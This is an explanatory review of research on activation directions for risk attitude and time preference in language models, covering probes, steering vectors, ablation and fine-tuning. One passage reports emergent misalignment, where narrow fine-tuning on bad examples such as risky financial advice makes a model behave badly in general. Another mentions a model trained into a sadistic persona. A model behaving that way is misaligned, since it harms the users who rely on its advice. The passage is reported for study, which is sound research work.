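# Activation directions for risk attitude and impatience in language models, and how fine-tuning on choices moves them

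## Risk attitude, impatience and the claim that each is a direction

A large language model is a program that has learned from text to predict how a passage continues. People use these models to answer questions, and increasingly as agents that make decisions on someone's behalf. Many of these decisions are between a safe option and a gamble, or between a small gain now and a larger one later, and models differ in how they choose. One simple explanation, which some researchers have proposed, is that the long lists of numbers a model computes while producing an answer contain a direction along which readiness to take risks varies, and perhaps another for impatience.

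Much of the interest in the idea comes from training experiments. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers to its internal state. When asked, the trained model also describes itself as risky or safe, though no training example told it so. If one addition can produce both the choices and the self-description, it might also explain why a disposition learned in one domain appears in others.

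### Measuring risk attitude and time preference

A gamble that pays $100 with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise has an expected value, or average payoff over many plays, of $50. An agent's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum it finds exactly as attractive as the gamble. If this sum is $40, the agent is risk-averse, since it would give up $10 of expected payoff to avoid the uncertainty. If it is $50, the agent is risk-neutral, and if it is $60, the agent is risk-seeking. Economists call the expected value minus the certainty equivalent the risk premium, which is $10, $0 and −$10 in these three cases.

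The same measure works for language models. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct for the most it would pay to enter a gamble. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, inferred the figure from choices. Their gamble paid 20 units of a game currency with a probability of 50%, the sure alternative ranged from 5 to 15 units, and each model faced each of the eleven offers 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 units, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues count the last figure as risk neutrality, presumably because a model that takes a sure 10, the gamble's expected value, but refuses a sure 9 scores about 9.5. Newer models were generally closer to neutral and steadier than older ones, though Anthropic's more cautious Claude Opus 5 was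 an exception. Experiments on directions need access to a model's internals, so they mostly use smaller models with published weights, which may have less settled risk attitudes than the newest commercial systems.

A low certainty equivalent has two possible causes. Someone who takes a sure $40 over the coin toss may dislike uncertainty, or may need $40 for a train ticket and have little use for more. Standard economic models represent both causes with one curve, but Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish attitude to risk from the marginal utility of money, which is how much each further dollar is worth to the person. Their test does not separate the two. Any direction that researchers identify from such choices has the same ambiguity. Moving a model's activations along it might change how the model responds to uncertainty, or only how much weight it gives to large sums.

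Time preference is defined in a parallel way, with a delayed sum in place of a gamble. *Approaching future rewards or waiting for them to arrive*, a study of human volunteers, gives the example of a person who prefers £50 now to £65 in three months, but prefers £70 in three months to £50 now. The study places the indifference point midway between the two later sums, at £67.50. The more impatient the person, the higher this point. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, measure impatience in a language model by the ratio of the later sum to the sooner one, which is 1.35 in this example. One can also convert the ratio into a yearly discount factor, (50/67.50)^(1/0.25), or about 0.30, which means that a pound due in a year is worth about 30 pence to this person today.

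*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule as V = λ(t)·r, where V is the value of a reward r after a delay t, and λ(t) is the weight for that delay. The agent takes the option with the higher value. For the volunteer above, λ at three months is 50/67.50, or 0.74. The formula has no separate term for doubt about whether the money will arrive. A cautious agent may refuse to wait because of that doubt, so a test of patience can also reflect risk attitude.

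### Activations, the residual stream and fine-tuning

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list. The running total is called the residual stream. In its course notes, the Bau Lab credits this idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). The total at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final total into a probability for every possible next token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each of its activations holds 8,192 numbers.

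Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. A single list of numbers added halfway through the layers can therefore influence many later computations. This helps explain how it could affect a bet, a piece of medical advice and a model's description of itself.

What a layer computes depends on its weights, large tables of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Adjusting all the weights is costly, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small adapter beside it, so that an input x produces

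Wx + BAx

where B and A are two thin matrices (a fixed scaling factor on the second term makes no difference to the argument). If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64, the rank that Wang and colleagues used, gives B 64 columns and A 64 rows, and so trains only 512,000 numbers, about 3% as many. The term BAx is what the adapter contributes for a given token. Nothing in the method forces it to point the same way for every token, so an adapter that ends up adding nearly the same vector everywhere has learned something simpler than it could have.

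### The arithmetic of directions

An activation of d numbers is a point in a space with d dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow v of length one in the same space. Researchers most often find a candidate direction by collecting activations on two contrasting sets of examples and subtracting one set's average from the other's. Zhu and colleagues did this as a comparison for their own method, with words such as "gamble" and "peril" in one set and "safety" and "guarantee" in the other. Mráz and Shenk subtracted the mean activation on short-term answers from the mean on long-term answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that if the examples come in matched pairs, averaging the difference within each pair gives the same vector.

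| Operation | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | v = μ₊ − μ₋, then divide by its length | finds a candidate direction |
| Projection | h·v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d | reads how far activation h lies along v |
| Steering | h + αv | pushes the activation along v with strength α |
| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | removes whatever part of h lies along v |
| Cosine similarity | a·b / (length of a × length of b) | compares the orientation of two vectors, from −1 to 1 |

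A two-dimensional example shows how projection, cosine similarity and steering are related. Suppose the vector v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, represents readiness to take risks. On some prompt the model's activation is (2, 1), so its projection onto v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. After fine-tuning on risky choices, the activation on the same prompt is (3.2, 2.6), and its projection is 3.2 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 4. Training has moved the activation by (1.2, 1.6), which equals 2v, so the cosine similarity between the shift and v is 1. Steering the original model with α = 2 would produce the same activation without training.

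Ablation removes the component of each activation along v. The first activation becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on v is zero. The second becomes (3.2, 2.6) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (0.8, −0.6), so ablation has removed the entire effect of training at this point in the network. If training had also moved the activation at right angles to v, that part of the change would have remained.

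In practice, subtracting averages captures every difference between the two sets of examples, including unwanted ones. Mráz and Shenk caution, for example, that their long-term answers also tend to be more abstract than their short-term ones. The recipe also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as straight directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) names this hypothesis as the basis of steering by addition. For time, it is at best an approximation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that horizons from seconds to centuries fall in order along a curve, so moving an activation in a straight line eventually takes it off the curve. Values of α are also not comparable across experiments, because activations differ in length between models and layers. In Mráz and Shenk's experiments, an α of 128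 amounts to between 36% and 63% of the usual length of an activation.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran the full sequence on a habit unrelated to risk. Llama-3.3-70B responds to some mildly awkward requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer, and did so on 40% of 50 test prompts. At the two extremes of steering, where the added vector was about as long as the activation itself, the rate was 0% and 86%, so the direction was sufficient to produce the habit. To test whether the direction was also necessary, Jalal-Kamali ablated it at all 80 layers, since later layers can write back what an earlier ablation removes. The number of prompts that drew a clarifying question fell from 21 to 9, compared with 19 when a random direction was ablated. The habit depended heavily on this direction, but nine prompts still triggered it in some other way.

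### How large a cosine has to be

Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas two random arrows on a sheet of paper often point roughly the same way. If a random vector in d dimensions has length one, the squares of its components add up to 1. No component is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine between the vector and a fixed direction behaves like any one of these components, so its typical size is about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.011 for the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B's activations.

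Jalal-Kamali's figures fit the rule. Directions from two separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the random control.

A cosine reported for risk or time can be unlikely to arise by chance and still mean almost no overlap. With so many dimensions, even a cosine of 0.04 is unlikely by chance, but one vector then accounts for only 0.16% (0.04²) of the other's squared length. The 1/√d rule also assumes that all orientations are equally likely, whereas activations in a real model vary far more along some axes than others. Two vectors from the same model can therefore have a cosine above 1/√d for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. Directions for unrelated concepts, or directions computed after shuffling the labels, are a stricter comparison than random ones.

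### The shared-direction explanation

Wang and colleagues offer what they call a fuzzy hypothesis that the model already represents a general concept such as risk before any fine-tuning, and that its circuits for many different tasks use this representation. Fine-tuning would then push activations towards the representation and change the model's behaviour on all of those tasks together. Applied to risk attitude and impatience, the claim is that a disposition learned in one domain appears in others because training shifts activations along one direction that they share. Five predictions follow from this claim.

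1. The attitude is readable along the direction. Projections should be higher when the model is about to gamble than when it is about to play safe, including on kinds of question that played no part in finding the direction.
2. Steering along the direction changes choices. Adding it should raise certainty equivalents and subtracting it should lower them, by more than a random vector of the same length does. For impatience, the sum that the model demands for waiting should move.
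3. Choice fine-tuning moves activations along the direction. The shift between the original and the trained model should have a large cosine with a risk direction that researchers found without using the trained model.
4. Directions from different domains coincide. A vector built from gambles over money should closely match one built from medical or career decisions.
5. Removing the direction removes the transfer. A model that has learned to gamble with money, and has grown bolder about health as a result, should lose that boldness once the direction is gone.

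These tests differ in how much they can establish. Reading and steering could both succeed even if fine-tuning never moves activations along the direction. Fine-tuning could also move activations along the right direction while something else it changed causes the new behaviour. The removal test addresses the claim most directly because it intervenes on the supposed cause of the transfer, but it also needs controls. A model that can no longer tell a risky option from a safe one will also stop showing a learned preference for risk, so researchers must check that the ablated model still understands the questions.

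Two domains might also share a direction only partly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) hypothesises that training and test prompts occupy overlapping regions of activation space before fine-tuning, and that new behaviour spreads from one to the other according to how much they overlap. If so, a partly shared direction should produce partial transfer, and the cosine between the two domains' directions should predict how much.

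### Rival explanations

A model may have separate directions for risk in casino bets, investments and health. Training data that covers many scenarios could shift all of them at once, which would look like a change in a single attitude, so transfer between domains does not by itself show that they share a direction. If the directions are separate, the cosines between them should be small, and ablating the money direction should leave the model's willingness to take health risks intact. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for separate directions. It found that the directions that best predict bankruptcy in three gambling games are nearly orthogonal, although the games also have a weak component in common.

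Another possibility is that training changes the model's persona, the kind of character whose answers it produces. In much of the text that models learn from, someone who always takes the gamble is reckless in other ways too. A similar effect occurs in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, often risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. According to *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), which summarises earlier studies, a few persona-related directions control this effect. A persona change would also act through one or a few shared directions, so large cosines between domains cannot rule it out. Testing behaviour unrelated to risk would help distinguish the two explanations. If a model trained on gambles also becomes rude or dishonest, the shared direction probably represents character more broadly, and the greater appetite for risk is one effect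 of changing it.

The most mundane alternative explanation is that the model learns the answer format rather than an attitude. Training examples for choices tend to look alike, with a short scenario, two labelled options and a one-letter reply, and a model can pick up habits tied to that layout. These habits can affect activation measurements. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, using the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding the average difference back into the fine-tuned model produces text that resembles the training data in both format and content. Behaviour can also depend on layout. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that two methods of training on demonstrations did best on the test set whose format was closest to their training data.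 When Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a small Qwen model investment questions with a deadline that only one option could meet, it picked the option that missed the deadline about half the time, and its choice depended largely on which option came first. A transfer test that keeps the layout of the training examples cannot separate such habits from an attitude, so tests that change the layout, for instance by asking for free-form advice, are more informative.

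These accounts can also be partly true at once. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector made of equal parts of a risk direction and an orthogonal format direction. Its cosine with the risk direction is 1/√2, or about 0.71. That is some sixty times the chance level in a space of 8,192 dimensions, yet half of the vector's squared length comes from the format direction.

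## Reading attitudes from activations, and why a readable signal may not drive the choice

If a language model has a direction for risk attitude or impatience, researchers should be able to read the attitude from the model's activations. They usually use a linear probe, which multiplies an activation h by a list of weights w and adds a constant b, giving the score w·h + b. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match a set of labels, such as "short-term" and "long-term". The researchers then test the probe on examples left out of training. The score is the projection of h onto w, scaled by the length of w and shifted by b, so the w of every linear probe is a candidate direction.

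A probe that does well on new examples shows that the activations hold the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. To process "a 50% chance of $100", a model has to represent both numbers, and a probe could probably recover them even if the model always took the safe option. Researchers can rule out some mistakes by testing the probe on differently worded examples or by shuffling the labels, since a probe that still does well on shuffled labels is fitting noise. But to find out whether the model uses the information, they have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

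In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between answering "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. A probe's direction can therefore combine a part that affects the model's answers with a larger part that has little effect on them.

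### Time horizons in a small Qwen model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of time preference, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 36 layers. Each example is a question followed by one possible answer. For a question about what an organisation should focus on, the short-term answer is "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and the long-term one is "Culture-building and capability development", neither of which mentions time. They trained a separate probe at each layer on 80% of 300 such pairs and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was about 80% at the first layer, passed 95% around layer 17 and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26, which is one error in 120 answers. When the labels were shuffled, accuracy stayed near 50%. The layer-26 probe also scored above 95% on a second set of answers that do mention time, such as "this quarter" and "20 years".

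These figures are limited evidence of preference because the model never chooses an answer. The label records which answer the researchers placed in the prompt, and the probe reads the last token of that answer. Probes on a very patient model and a very impatient one could both reach 99.2%, as long as both models could distinguish short-term text from long-term text.

The same study also used activation patching to test which components affect choices. In this method, researchers copy the output of one component from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and measure how far the answer moves. Across 71 pairs of investment questions, the largest effect came from layer 24's attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention at layer 21 and the feed-forward parts of layers 31 and 35 had the next largest effects. Patching, probing and two gradient-based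 estimates that take less compute all pointed to layers 17–35.

That range covers more than half of the network and is not specific to time, since probes there also detected whether a chain of arithmetic contained an error, with about 95% accuracy. The error and time directions were no more aligned than expected by chance.

Within this region, Rios-Sialer and colleagues mapped activations from 4,588 investment questions, most of which stated a deadline between one second and five centuries away. The activations fall along a curve in order of deadline, but the curve's orientation changes from one part of the prompt to another. Short deadlines lie on the negative side of the main axis at the end of one section and on the positive side at the end of the next. A direction fitted at one token could therefore order the deadlines in reverse at another.

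The orientation settles at the turn boundary, the few fixed tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply. At the first of these tokens, activations are ordered by deadline, but those for questions where the model will choose the short-term option overlap with those where it will choose the long-term one. Three tokens later the two groups are separate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that attention in layers 18–24 turns a graded representation of time into a binary preference. However, by the last of these tokens the groups are separate even in early layers, before the proposed conversion. This early separation presumably reflects something in the question that correlates with the choice, such as the deadline itself.

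The same Qwen model also fails to act on information that its activations contain. Given a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, it picked the investment that could not pay out before the deadline about half the time. With deadlines of one, two or five years, swapping the order of the options changed its answer at least 94% of the time. With no deadline, it chose the ten-year option 96% of the time and order hardly mattered, so it does have a stable default. Several larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost always chose the option that could pay out in time. The failure may therefore be more typical of small models than of language models in general.

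Finally, Rios-Sialer and colleagues added the direction from the layer-26 probe to activations at different layers. They measured the log-probability of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer, averaged over 20 questions. Without steering, this difference was 0.17. At a steering strength of 20, it rose to about 0.7 at layers 19–22 but only to 0.40 at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. The largest difference was 1.39, at layer 22 with a strength of 50, which makes the odds of the long-term answer about 3.4 times what they were without steering. Steering also changed free-form advice more at layer 19 than at layer 26. On a scale from −10 to +10 for how long-term the advice was, steering towards the short term at a strength of 50 lowered the average by 5.7 points at layer 19 and by 0.1 at layer 26.

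A plausible explanation is that attention at layers 21 and 24 helps to form the choice, so a change at layer 26 comes too late to affect that step. The signal may be clearest at layer 26 because the model has already computed most of the choice by then. The steering test doesn't measure impatience directly, since it measures a leaning towards long-term answers and not how much extra money the model must be offered to wait. Mráz and Shenk tested choices between money now and money later on another Qwen3 model, and their time-horizon vector did change those choices.

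### A direction for settled outcomes that leaves wagers unchanged

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) starts from what economists call the realization effect: people tend to take more risk after an open, or paper, loss and less after a settled one. A gambler who is 100 francs down and still at the table has an open loss. The loss is settled once the money has changed hands.

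Walsh and Barkett looked for a direction in Gemma 3 4B that encodes whether an outcome is settled. This affects risk-taking in people, but it is a fact about the situation, so a direction that encodes it is not a risk-attitude direction.

The direction is a difference-of-means vector at layer 18, computed from 756 matched pairs of prompts by subtracting the mean activation for the open versions from the mean for the settled versions. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the settled version projected further along the direction than the open version. For the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice, the figure was 81%, and the average gap between the two versions was only a third as large.

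Across all prompts, a projection one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84.44 Swiss francs (CHF) larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Walsh and Barkett then controlled for features of the prompt, including its domain, the amount at stake, whether it described a gain or a loss, and which language model had written it. The difference fell to 5.21 CHF, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.776). The controls also included the main contrast, whether the outcome was settled or open, so this figure reflects only the remaining variation. Within pairs, a larger gap in projection between the two versions did not go with a larger gap in behaviour. The correlation was 0.072 for wagers and 0.001 for a separate risk rating from 1 to 5.

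Steering had no clear effect either. Walsh and Barkett added the direction at the final token with strengths of −50, +50, +75, +100 and +150, and obtained about 475 usable answers at each strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 CHF at every positive strength, but it also rose by about 12 CHF at −50, where it should have fallen if steering worked. The median change was zero at every strength.

Walsh and Barkett think the direction most likely tracks the status of the outcome without feeding into the computation that produces the number. They argue that if the push had only been too weak, using a negative strength would still have reversed the effect. This argument is unconvincing because if the push was too weak to matter, the measured effects would be only noise, which can have either sign.

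The paper's diagnostic test suggests that the intervention was weak. Without steering, the model correctly classified outcomes as settled or open only 52% of the time, and it called most of them open. Steering at strength +100 raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12%. These figures are rough because some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. Still, if steering barely changes whether the model classifies a loss as settled, it is unlikely to change a bet that depends on that classification.

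It is also unclear whether the model's wagers depend on settled outcomes. In a separate test that pooled 25 models, wagers were higher after large settled losses than after small ones, whereas people become more cautious after a settled loss. If the model's wagers do not depend on settled outcomes, a direction could represent those outcomes perfectly and still have no effect on wagers. The null result therefore shows that an easily read direction can fail to control wagers, but it is little evidence about whether a true risk direction would also fail.

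### A probe direction that does move choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and let it choose one to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included coding, fiction, mathematics and harmful requests. From the model's choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the model chose the task. They then trained a probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the task's prompt. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and 0.83 when the tasks came from topics absent from training. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, which represents only the content of the task, predicted the utilities less accurately.

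This direction has a large effect on choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23, a vector 6% as long as a typical activation made the model choose the task with the added vector 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, the model chose that same task 1% of the time. A random vector of the same length had no effect. As in the Qwen experiments, the best layer for steering was earlier than the best layer for reading (layer 32).

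The same vector works when a prompt gives the model another persona. An evil persona's utilities correlate slightly negatively with the default assistant's (−0.15), but the assistant's probe predicts them with a correlation of 0.24. Across six personas, steering moved how often the model chose the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas". The current version more cautiously says that some preference information transfers.

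Transfer was close to zero when the persona came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. The team trained the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B to behave sadistically, and the original model's probe then had a correlation of −0.10 with the new preferences. This matters for the shared-direction explanation, which requires a fine-tuned model to keep using a direction it already had.

Adding the vector is enough to control a choice, but the model can choose without it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices.

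| Direction and model | Labels behind the direction | Reading | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, Qwen3-4B (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | short-term or long-term answer text | 99.2% accuracy | odds of a long-term answer rise 3.4 times |
| Settled outcome, Gemma 3 4B (Walsh and Barkett) | settled or open outcome in the prompt | 91% of new pairs in the right order | median wager does not change |
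| Preference, Gemma-3-27B (Gilg and colleagues) | the model's choices between tasks | correlation of 0.87 | favoured task goes from 1% to 99% |
| Preference, Qwen-3.5-122B (Gilg and colleagues) | the model's choices between tasks | correlation of 0.95 | favoured task gains about 6 points |

Several differences could explain why the preference vector works and the settled-outcome direction does not. Gilg and colleagues took their labels from choices and tried to change choices of the same kind. Walsh and Barkett took theirs from a feature of the scenario and tried to change the size of a bet, which requires the model to connect the two. Gilg and colleagues also tried 20 layers and intervened at the tokens that describe the options, which the model processes before it decides, while Walsh and Barkett used one layer and the final token. Walsh and Barkett's model was also smaller, and a free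 choice of any number up to 1,000 may be harder to shift than a choice between two tasks.

The labels cannot be the whole explanation. On Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues used the same kind of labels and their probe was more accurate than on Gemma, but steering had almost no effect, even at strengths up to 40 times larger. However, this was a pilot on ten pairs of tasks, and the model's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network, may respond differently to steering. The most informative next step would be to repeat the wager experiment across many layers and token positions, as Walsh and Barkett propose.

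The preference vector is not a risk direction either. Adding it to the words of a coding task makes the model choose to code. Adding it to the words that describe a gamble would probably make the model take the gamble, without necessarily changing its general attitude to uncertainty. A test of a risk direction should therefore apply the same vector to the whole prompt and measure whether choices shift towards whichever option is riskier.

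### Accuracy is a poor guide to control

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) trained one probe for how cautious or bold a model is and another for how readily it uses tools. Each probe explained about 79% of the variation in its labels, and their vectors were of similar length. Steering with the tool-use vector increased the behaviour, while steering with the risk vector at best left it unchanged. The study concludes that the risk signal accompanies cautious or bold behaviour but does not help cause it.

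Larger comparisons also suggest that a direction can separate examples well without steering the model well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) built vectors for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how far apart the positive and negative activations were and how well steering worked. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which examines how a model handles conflicting instructions, the direction that separated the examples best steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition. An average of several probes worked much better. In their gambling experiments, Lee and colleagues also distinguish directions that reveal a tendency from directions that control it.

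A failure to steer is harder to interpret than a success. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probe directions to try to correct false statements in seven models at six strengths, and corrected none. It suggests that the direction may accompany the error without causing it, or that the intervention may have used the wrong layer, position or strength. Either explanation could also apply to the risk vector in the 35-billion-parameter model. Researchers cannot resolve this by comparing vectors, because *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that the cosine between a detection direction and a control direction does not predict how steerable a behaviour is.

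### What else a probe for risk or time may pick up

A direction that predicts an attitude accurately and also steers choices may still represent something else, such as prompt wording. In the wager experiment, most of the 84 CHF association between activations and risk-taking came from differences between kinds of prompt. The 80% accuracy at the first layer of Qwen3-4B may also come from individual words, because the model has done little processing by then. Matched pairs reduce this problem if the two versions differ only in the property of interest.

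Payoff size is another confound. Mikaelson and colleagues found that when the decision maker's risk tolerance is unspecified, a Llama model's default switches between risk-averse and risk-neutral as the stakes change. If the cautious choices in a training set also involve larger sums, a probe trained to detect caution may instead detect the size of the sums.

Measures of patience depend on the amounts too. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a Qwen3-4B model a standard questionnaire and fitted a discount rate k, where a sum A due in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now. The model's k was 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people, so $100 due in 100 days would be worth $80 now to the model and about $43 to a person. When they instead varied the delayed sum until the model's answer flipped, the median k was 0.018, which would make the model slightly more impatient than people. A probe trained to predict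 the model's patience would have had different targets under the two procedures.

Two models can also make different choices because they estimate the risk of an option differently. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates this from willingness to take risks by plotting each model's decisions against that model's own risk estimates. A model that acts at a higher estimated risk than another is more willing to take risks, even if their estimates differ in a particular case. By this measure, five of six models kept the same order across three tasks. Studies of activation directions could use this method by asking the steered model to estimate the chance of a bad outcome as well as to choose. If steering lowers both the estimate and the model's caution, the drop in caution may come entirely from the lower estimate rather than from a change in risk attitude.

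The most serious confound for the time direction is abstraction. "Firefighting and troubleshooting" is both more short-term and more concrete than "Culture-building and capability development". Rios-Sialer and colleagues had two language models score every pair for unwanted differences, including how specific the wording was, but they selected pairs by average score, so a pair could pass even if its answers differed in specificity. Success on the answers that mention dates does not rule out this confound, because products to ship this quarter are also more concrete than technologies that will matter in 20 years. Steering also changed both at once, moving advice between immediate practical steps and talk of resilience and shared purpose. A better test would include concrete long-term answers, such as planting an oak, and abstract short-term ones, such as restoring calm today. A time direction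 should group planting an oak with the other long-term answers, while an abstraction direction would group it with troubleshooting.

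## Steering a model towards or away from risk

Zhu and colleagues tried to steer Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's risk-taking with a vector derived from the model's own preferences among gambles. They compared it with two others, one derived from the sums the model would pay for the same gambles and one from a list of words about risk and safety.

### Building a vector from 3,000 choices

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, every gamble pays $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differ. The model is given two gambles, labelled A and B, and picks one. The experimenters keep the chosen gamble, pair it with a new one drawn at random from all possible sets of probabilities, shuffle the order and ask again. The prompt never mentions earlier choices. They collected 3,000 choices this way.

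The procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a probability distribution by moving step by step from one point to another. Suppose that π(z) measures how much the model likes gamble z. When the model holds z and sees a rival z′, it should switch with probability

A(z′, z) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

This is the Barker acceptance rule. If the model's preference π is three times as strong for gamble X as for gamble Y, the model should switch from Y to X 75% of the time and from X to Y 25% of the time. With only these two gambles, the chain would be at X three quarters of the time, because moves in the two directions then balance (¼ × 75% = ¾ × 25%). With the full range of gambles, the chain visits each one in proportion to π, so the distribution of chosen gambles shows the model's preferences.

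This only works if the model's choices at least roughly follow the rule. A model that always picked the better gamble, with no randomness, would settle on the best gamble it was offered. Zhu and colleagues argue that the rule suits language models because it closely resembles standard models of noisy choice.

They then offered the model one gamble at a time, asked for a single word on how appealing it was, and recorded the activations. To connect activations h with preference scores y, they used Lasso regression, which chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

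Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

with λ = 10 (some versions also rescale the first term). An activation in this model holds 3,584 numbers, according to *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), and the penalty λ sets many of their weights to zero. When several numbers carry the same information, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, so the result is one of many vectors that could predict the preferences about equally well. The weights, scaled to length one, are the steering vector.

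The certainty-equivalent vector uses the same gambles, activations and regression, but y is the model's answer when it starts with $100 and is asked for the most it would pay to play. The word-list vector is the difference between the mean activations for 20 risk words and 19 safety words. The lists differ in more than risk, since "loss" is in one and "gain" is in the other. Most of the risk words, such as "hazard" and "threat", also name dangers rather than a willingness to face them.

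Another problem is that the labels used to fit the two regression vectors measure how attractive a gamble is, which presumably depends mostly on how much it pays. A 90% chance of $100 appeals to cautious and bold people alike. Risk attitude shows up in comparisons between gambles with the same expected value, such as a certain $50 and an even chance of $0 or $100. A vector fitted to the whole range of gambles may therefore represent a gamble's overall appeal more than a taste for uncertainty.

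### Effects on choices, ratings and text

Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices. One was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and another between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. The other two replaced these gains with losses. People tend to play safe when a large gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and to gamble in the other two cases. The experimenters added each vector at every token, with multipliers from −900 to +900, and read off the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". They scored each layer by its steerability:

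Steerability = ¼ Σ (p₊(zᵢ) − p₋(zᵢ))

Here p₊ is the probability of choosing the risky option in choice i with a multiplier of +900, and p₋ is the same probability at −900. Suppose positive steering gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, and negative steering gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The differences are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, so the steerability is 0.5. The score would also be 0.5 if negative steering caused the whole difference and positive steering had no effect, so it has to be read alongside the unsteered probabilities.

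Steering with the Markov-chain and certainty-equivalent vectors at their best layers made the model more willing to gamble when the multiplier was positive and less willing when it was negative. The word-list vector had little effect.

| Vector | Source of the labels | Effect on choices | Best layer for choices | Best layer for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 20 risk words and 19 safety words | small | 41 | 2 |
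| Certainty equivalent | the most the model would pay for each gamble | both directions | 39 | 28 |
| Markov chain | 3,000 choices between gambles | both directions | 39 | 8 |

In a separate task, the model rated 150 real-world risks, such as bungee jumping, betting on horses and passing off someone else's work as one's own, from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky). With positive multipliers, the Markov-chain vector had a slightly larger effect than the certainty-equivalent vector (t = 2.41) and a far larger one than the word-list vector (t = 88.95). Zhu and colleagues conclude that both behaviour-derived vectors consistently outperformed the word-list vector. This does not hold for negative multipliers, where their tests show that the word-list vector moved ratings more than the certainty-equivalent vector did (t = 16.70). Large t values also cannot replace a control, because any vector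 that shifted most ratings the same way would produce one. The tests treat the 150 events as the sample, but there is only one vector of each kind.

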